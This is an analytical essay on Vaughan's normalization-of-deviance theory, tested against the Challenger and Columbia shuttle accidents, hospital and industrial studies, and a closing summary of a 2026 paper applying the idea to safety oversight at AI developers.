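In a reply to Tufte, Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) say the engineers had O-ring temperatures for only two flights, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F. Boisjoly had asked in September 1985 for the air temperatures at earlier launches, along with other data, but received none of it. Air temperatures would not have been enough anyway, since in January 1985 the air had warmed to 64°F while the rings were still at 53°F. They add that Tufte scored the wrong kind of damage. The engineers mainly feared blow-by, which was much worse on the colder flight. At 53°F the soot was jet black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around the joints, whereas at 75°F it was light gray and covered arcs of 30 to 40 degrees. They concede that two cases make a weak argument, but say a cautious engineer would still refuse to launch so far outside past experience.

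They also accuse Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures. This seems wrong, because the Commission's plot labels the same kind of figures "calculated joint temperature". But their main defense holds, because Tufte faults the engineers for not plotting numbers they had tried and failed to get.

The organizations were more at fault than the engineers. NASA had the launch records, but neither it nor Thiokol had analyzed them for the effect of temperature, and Thiokol's September 1985 presentation to Marshall on the seals did not mention temperature. Vaughan is therefore right that the engineers lacked the data that NASA's norms required, but the data were missing largely because nobody had assembled them. Plotting the records against temperature might well have stopped the launch. Mason testified that during the caucus the managers had discussed the lack of a direct correlation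 with temperature. Hardy had said he would not overrule Thiokol, so the plot would only have had to keep four Thiokol managers from changing their minds.

### Rules, knowledge and blame

People who argue about Vaughan's book often treat three separate questions as one: whether the managers broke rules, whether they knew the danger, and who is responsible.

Vaughan's claim that nobody broke any rules is defensible for the night of the teleconference, but not certain. Aldrich testified that the program's requirements obliged managers to bring critical problems to Level II, and through him to Level I. Mulloy answered that no launch criterion mentioned the temperature of the joint, that he had needed no waiver, and that Level III had resolved the issue. His call about the parachutes supports Vaughan's picture of him. The launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area and required him to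 discuss it, so he called Aldrich late that night about the parachutes but didn't mention the seals.

McDonald raised another possible violation, since he understood that the motor was qualified only between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the lower limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so large a mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even if the air were at 100 below zero for several hours. McDonald's engineering objection is hard to answer, but Mulloy may have read the rule correctly.

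The sociologist Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found the book mostly persuasive but thought Vaughan made too much of compliance. He wrote that her argument against the charge of malfeasance too often came down to insisting that people had followed the rules, "which tends to assume what needs to be proven." That criticism is fair, and Hardy's statement that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection is better evidence of good faith, because Boisjoly, who had every reason to be hostile, confirmed it. Someone determined to launch whatever the danger would hardly have given the contractor a veto.

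Meiksins also suspected that Thiokol's engineers had been more worried before January 1986 than Vaughan could tell, since she had limited access to events inside the company. She did have some contact with its engineers. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) reports that Boisjoly was one of the two engineers who taught her how the joints worked. But the Rogers Commission found signs of deeper alarm. In October 1985 Ebeling opened a report to McDonald with the word "HELP!" and complained that others were delaying the team working on the seals. By December he believed that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the problem. Asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

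Robison and colleagues go further, writing that the engineers believed no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed, and that the engineers had argued this to NASA in August 1985 and lost. Thiokol's briefing that August and Boisjoly's 1986 testimony don't support this, since both treated normal flights as acceptable. Meiksins was probably right about Ebeling, but private doubts at Thiokol are not evidence that NASA's managers knew they were gambling.

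*Power to Explore* summarizes the Commission as concluding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Most of the dispute is about which of these is true. Managers who knew would be guilty of something close to amoral calculation, while those who only should have known would be negligent, which is compatible with Vaughan's claim that they made a mistake.

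Responsibility is harder to settle. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studies accidents in complex technologies, objected in his 1999 afterword to *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation. But Vaughan does trace the pressure on NASA to budget decisions by the White House and Congress, and Meiksins credits her with showing that the focus on middle managers distracts from the responsibility of political and organizational elites. This is a good answer to Perrow for the years before the launch, but a less convincing one for the caucus, in which four managers overruled engineers who no longer shared their beliefs.

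The relationship between NASA and Thiokol also involved power. Meiksins points out that Thiokol seemed willing to voice its concerns only after NASA asked, and that NASA then reacted aggressively. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" its data, whereas Mulloy insisted that Thiokol had asked for the caucus. Both may be right, since a contractor whose customer has rejected its advice would probably reconsider without being ordered to. Lund said he had never heard such comments from Marshall before, though Mason claimed they made little difference to him. Vaughan's partial reply is that the same engineers had earlier brought about a two-month delay, so Thiokol could sometimes say no.

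In 1992, four years before Vaughan's book, the criminologist Ronald Kramer classed the accident as a state-corporate crime. The term refers to serious harm that a government body and a company cause together while pursuing a shared goal. It can include acts that break no law, so Vaughan's findings about NASA's rules do not refute Kramer. But a state-corporate crime can occur without anyone knowingly doing wrong, so the label doesn't show what the managers intended.

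Boisjoly's complaint about sounding like puppets is the hardest to dismiss, since Vaughan herself calls her explanation deterministic. She can reply that he stopped arguing when the managers took over, and that he defended their right to decide. But everyone in the room worked in the same culture, so culture does not explain why Thompson and Boisjoly got up to argue while others sat silent, or why Lund changed his vote. When the Commission asked Lund about the reversed burden of proof, he did not blame the culture, but said he "should have detected that" and did not.

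## Does the theory explain other failures?

Vaughan ended her book by predicting another shuttle accident, because she thought the conditions behind the first were returning. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. The prediction alone proves little, because Feynman had reported that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the 88 flights after Challenger, up to and including Columbia's last, was 1 − 0.99^88, or nearly 60 percent. A harder test is whether her theory explains how the second accident happened.

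### Foam and O-rings

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. The foam made a hole in the wing's heat protection. Sixteen days later, as the shuttle reentered the atmosphere, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure.

The shuttle's specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this may have happened on every mission. After the first strikes, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, as they had with the seals. They later classed such strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers had classified earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank as in-flight anomalies, but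 they gave this one a lower status. They scheduled the corrective work for after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

The discussions during Columbia's last flight also resembled the teleconference of 1986. Engineers who had seen film of the strike wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled the first request and told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, without explaining how. The engineers could hardly prove the wing was damaged without seeing it. Boeing, a contractor, estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the impact was 400 times outside the model's validated limits. When Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked whether anyone had anything else to say, the worried engineers kept quiet.

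NASA's political situation had changed little. Its funding rose after Challenger and then fell, and in the 1990s it adopted the motto "faster, better, cheaper". By early 2003 the shuttle program had no slack left in its schedule to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. Ham was due to manage launch preparations for the next shuttle flight and wanted to avoid delaying it.

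NASA had also kept some of its old weaknesses. The Rogers Commission had asked for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but the safety staff at each center were still funded by the programs they were meant to check. The Board found one person holding at least three safety positions. No safety representative had taken part in the Challenger teleconference, and although safety staff did attend the meetings about the foam, they listened and agreed.

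According to Vaughan, NASA revised its procedures after Challenger, and the managers responsible were transferred or retired early. The same pattern returned under different people before the Columbia accident, which is good evidence against explaining either accident by the character of a few managers.

### Where the match is weaker

In *Changing NASA* (2006), a chapter for a NASA history volume, Vaughan points out two differences between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. NASA had expected damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the design stage and budgeted for replacing them, so when foam damaged tiles on the first flight, engineers already regarded this as maintenance. Worried engineers had also written a series of memos about the O-rings, but investigators found nothing similar about the foam.

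Vaughan takes this to mean that normalization had gone even further in the second case. But it also means the foam fits her process less closely, because that process begins with a signal of danger. Engineers seem to have felt little alarm about the foam because they already had a category for the damage. This looks more like a single early classification error that nobody corrected than a gradual change of mind.

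A third difference is that Columbia's managers held engineers to rules that they did not follow themselves. The Board found that an "informal chain of command" had shaped decisions about Columbia outside NASA's procedures. Ham's team did not meet on a regular schedule, and it relied heavily on a tile expert who lacked the expertise to assess damage to the wing's leading edge. Yet managers apologized to the Defense Department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels". Vaughan had concluded that conformity caused the Challenger disaster, but that is at most half true of Columbia. Perrow's complaint that she put culture in the place of power is stronger for Columbia than for the years before Challenger.

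The Board's report also makes the parallel look closer than it was. NASA raised the booster joint's criticality rating in 1982, but the report describes a demotion from Criticality 1 to 1R and compares it with the lower status given to the foam strike of October 2002.

### How independent was the confirmation?

Vaughan wrote chapter 8 of the Board's report, where that comparison appears. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), she is unusually frank about how this happened. Admiral Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, read her book two weeks after the accident and recommended it to his colleagues. Copies soon circulated in the Board's offices, along with a shorter article of hers. She testified in April 2003, and by the time she came to help with the drafts in June, they already contained her concepts. The three planned chapters on the accident's social causes also matched the three parts of her explanation.

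Vaughan then pushed the report further toward her theory. The outline had ranked the social causes by importance, and she persuaded the Board to treat them as equal and connected. Gehman objected that history was "a scene setter, not a cause", so she offered to write a chapter showing that it was a cause. She joined the staff, and the Board published the chapter as "History as Cause". She also argued with the Air Force investigators working on the organizational chapter, who had leaned toward social psychology. She noticed that the sociological content drifted whenever she was away.

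Vaughan writes that no competing theory of NASA's part in the accident entered public discussion. She rightly counts this as a success in bringing sociology to the public, but it also makes the investigation a weaker test of her theory. The Board had adopted her framework so early that it was unlikely to try hard to explain the evidence another way.

The underlying facts don't depend on Vaughan, however. Within days of the Columbia accident, before Gehman had read the book, the shuttle program manager told reporters that NASA had been "comfortable" with the foam. The budget cuts, the postponed repair and the refused photographs are all documented. The theory could also have failed on schedule pressure. When Vaughan testified, she had found no evidence that it had directly affected the decisions about Columbia, and she regarded this as a real difference from Challenger. A field investigator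 supplied the evidence shortly before the Board's deadline. Investigators who know what evidence a theory needs are more likely to find it, but the NASA deadline behind the schedule pressure was real.

The Columbia accident is therefore strong evidence that NASA repeated a pattern, but weaker evidence that Vaughan's three causes explain the pattern better than any alternative.

### Which anomalies does an organization normalize?

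The most useful evidence from the Columbia inquiry may be the problems that NASA did not accept. The Board's investigators found that, in the same period, NASA had stopped launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and cracked balls in tie-rod assemblies. This is close to a controlled comparison, because NASA had the same budget, schedule and hierarchy in each case. The culture of production and structural secrecy therefore cannot by themselves explain why NASA fixed the wiring but tolerated the foam.

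Vaughan answers that the wiring and the tie rods gave clear signals of danger, while foam strikes and eroded O-rings were "ill-structured" problems with ambiguous signs. The Board concluded that ill-structured problems might be the riskiest because they are easy to normalize.

This predicts which anomalies an organization will accept, but only if someone can judge the strength of a signal without knowing how the organization responded to it. The Board's report does not do so consistently. It calls the foam strike of October 2002 "a strong signal of danger", although NASA accepted it, and then explains that engineers redefined it as weak. On that reasoning any accepted anomaly can count as a weak signal. Neither the official paperwork nor the kind of fault is a reliable guide to a signal's strength. NASA accepted erosion in a joint that it had rated Criticality 1, and it stopped flights because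 of a cracked fuel duct but, by Feynman's account, tolerated cracked turbine blades. A fair test would have outside engineers rate a set of anomalies for ambiguity without being told which ones had stopped a launch.

### From accepted damage to broken rules

Other researchers have applied Vaughan's idea outside NASA. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed work on it from high-risk industries in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 separate records and kept 33, including 14 on healthcare and nine on process industries such as oil, chemicals and nuclear power. They excluded papers that discussed only the shuttle. They identified seven recurring components in the papers they kept: risk normalization, production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture,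 a lack of negative consequences, and the response to early warnings.

The components appeared in every main sector, but unevenly. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Risk normalization, by which Sedlar and colleagues mean people becoming desensitized to a danger, is the component closest to what Vaughan described at NASA. Fewer than half of the 33 papers discussed it, including eight of the nine process-industry papers but only three of the healthcare ones.

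The review is better evidence that the concept is popular than that it is correct. Most of the papers relied on secondary data, and many were essays. Only one person coded them, nobody has tested the resulting model, and Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the papers for quality. They also could not get the full text of 20 papers that had passed the earlier screening. A more basic problem is that they searched for the term and similar ones, so they mostly found authors who already thought it applied. We cannot tell from such a search how often someone looked for normalization and did not find it.

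Sedlar and colleagues also define the concept differently from Vaughan, whose original case concerned deviations in hardware. Their definition covers people who repeatedly deviate from standard operating procedures without suffering for it, such as firefighters who skip safety checks and clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors early to save time.

Some hospital researchers use Vaughan's term more broadly than she did. For *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues (2022) interviewed 165 people at three hospitals in two countries about when they would raise a concern. One deterrent was that a problem had become normal where they worked. A senior staff member described a doctor who had found the hospital's process for requesting blood oddly loose when he arrived, and who said that people eventually accept it. That is fairly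 close to Vaughan's process, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues also apply her term to disrespectful and aggressive behavior. One interviewee complained to a nursing team leader about a doctor's conduct and was told, in effect, that this was just what he did, but still thought it unacceptable.

In that second example the deviance is misconduct, and at least one person knows it. People tolerate it because confronting a colleague is unpleasant or frightening, which is a different problem from sincerely believing that a damaged seal is safe. Managers can respond to staff who break sound rules by enforcing them, but enforcement would have done little about engineers who had already followed the rules. The newer meaning may well describe something common and dangerous, but evidence for it does not necessarily support Vaughan's account of Challenger.

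Vaughan herself has warned about applying her theory to other failures. She writes in *NASA Revisited* that sociologists who advise on policy risk "constructing false analogies", and that she could confidently apply the theory to Columbia only because she had access to the original evidence.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Researchers usually look for normalization after a disaster. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* (Wiig, Calderwood and O'Hara, 2024), for example, illustrates it in healthcare with the children's heart surgery unit at Bristol, the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust and the maternity services at Morecambe Bay, all of which became known through public inquiries into their failures. If successful hospitals also work under pressure and tolerate small lapses, then finding pressure and tolerated lapses at Bristol does not show that they caused the deaths there. The shuttle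 program raises the same difficulty. Vaughan says that many parts showed anomalies on every mission, so NASA must have accepted many that never hurt anyone.

The launches that NASA stopped give defenders of the theory a partial answer, since they allow a comparison within one organization. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also looked beyond failures. The first hospital they studied had commissioned the work after a serious case of harm to patients, but they chose the second partly because it had worked to improve its culture, and the third because it was in another country. However, they did not measure whether normalization led to worse care. The theory still lacks a count of how many normalized problems end in disaster and how many do not.

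Hindsight creates a related problem, because outsiders usually call a practice "deviance" once they know the outcome. This is less of a problem for the shuttle, because NASA's own specifications ruled out foam strikes and eroded seals before either had happened, so anyone could have identified the departure at the time. The problem is harder to answer where nobody wrote down a standard in advance, as with a doctor's tone of voice.

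Distinguishing normalization from learning is harder. Engineers are supposed to revise their expectations as they gain experience, and a part's survival of unexpected damage is some evidence that it is safe. But they also have to judge how strong that evidence is. If a shuttle had a 12 percent chance of being lost on each flight, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 24 flights. The 24 successes before Challenger were therefore good evidence only against very large risks. Engineers who learn from experience would treat such a record as weak support and look for tests that could prove them wrong. NASA treated the safe flights as much stronger support than that.

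This suggests some signs people could check for before a failure. They could ask whether an organization raises its limit each time something exceeds it, whether it downgrades a problem without new tests, and whether the date for a permanent repair keeps slipping past the next launch. They could also ask whether engineers have to prove that a launch is unsafe or managers have to prove that it is safe. All of these signs were visible in NASA's records before one or both accidents.

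Another possibility is to count reports of anomalies. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 analysis by Dillon and colleagues, who found that the number of anomalies reported per shuttle mission tended to fall in the years before each accident. Dillon and colleagues thought engineers had stopped reporting familiar problems, but engineers could also have fixed them, so the count is useful only alongside a record of repairs. For hospitals, Wiig and colleagues propose analyzing patients' complaints together rather than one by one. They cite early evidence that patients' online ratings are associated with death and infection rates. But signs that appear before disasters may be just as common in organizations that avoid them, and researchers would have to track both kinds of organization to find out.

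### AI developers

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that four mechanisms are present at the companies building the most advanced AI. Structural secrecy is Vaughan's own term, and production pressure comes from her culture of production. False assurance from prior success corresponds to part of her production of culture, in which safe flights became precedents. The fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, is largely their addition. Vaughan described safety staff who depended on the program they checked, whereas Barkett and colleagues mean regulators who grow too close to an industry and AI developers who write and enforce their own safety policies.

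Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy with Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They also cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as consistent evidence from every sector, but the review does not support so broad a claim. They acknowledge the limits of their case. The full evidence exists only after a failure, and they concede that "consistency is not proof", since resignations by safety researchers and revised safety policies would also fit companies that were learning. AI faults are harder to measure than an eroded O-ring, AI developers are more aware of their risks than NASA was, and the argument partly conflates companies with states. They propose checking what prompts companies to revise their safety policies, which should be new safety information if they are learning and competitive events if they are normalizing deviance.
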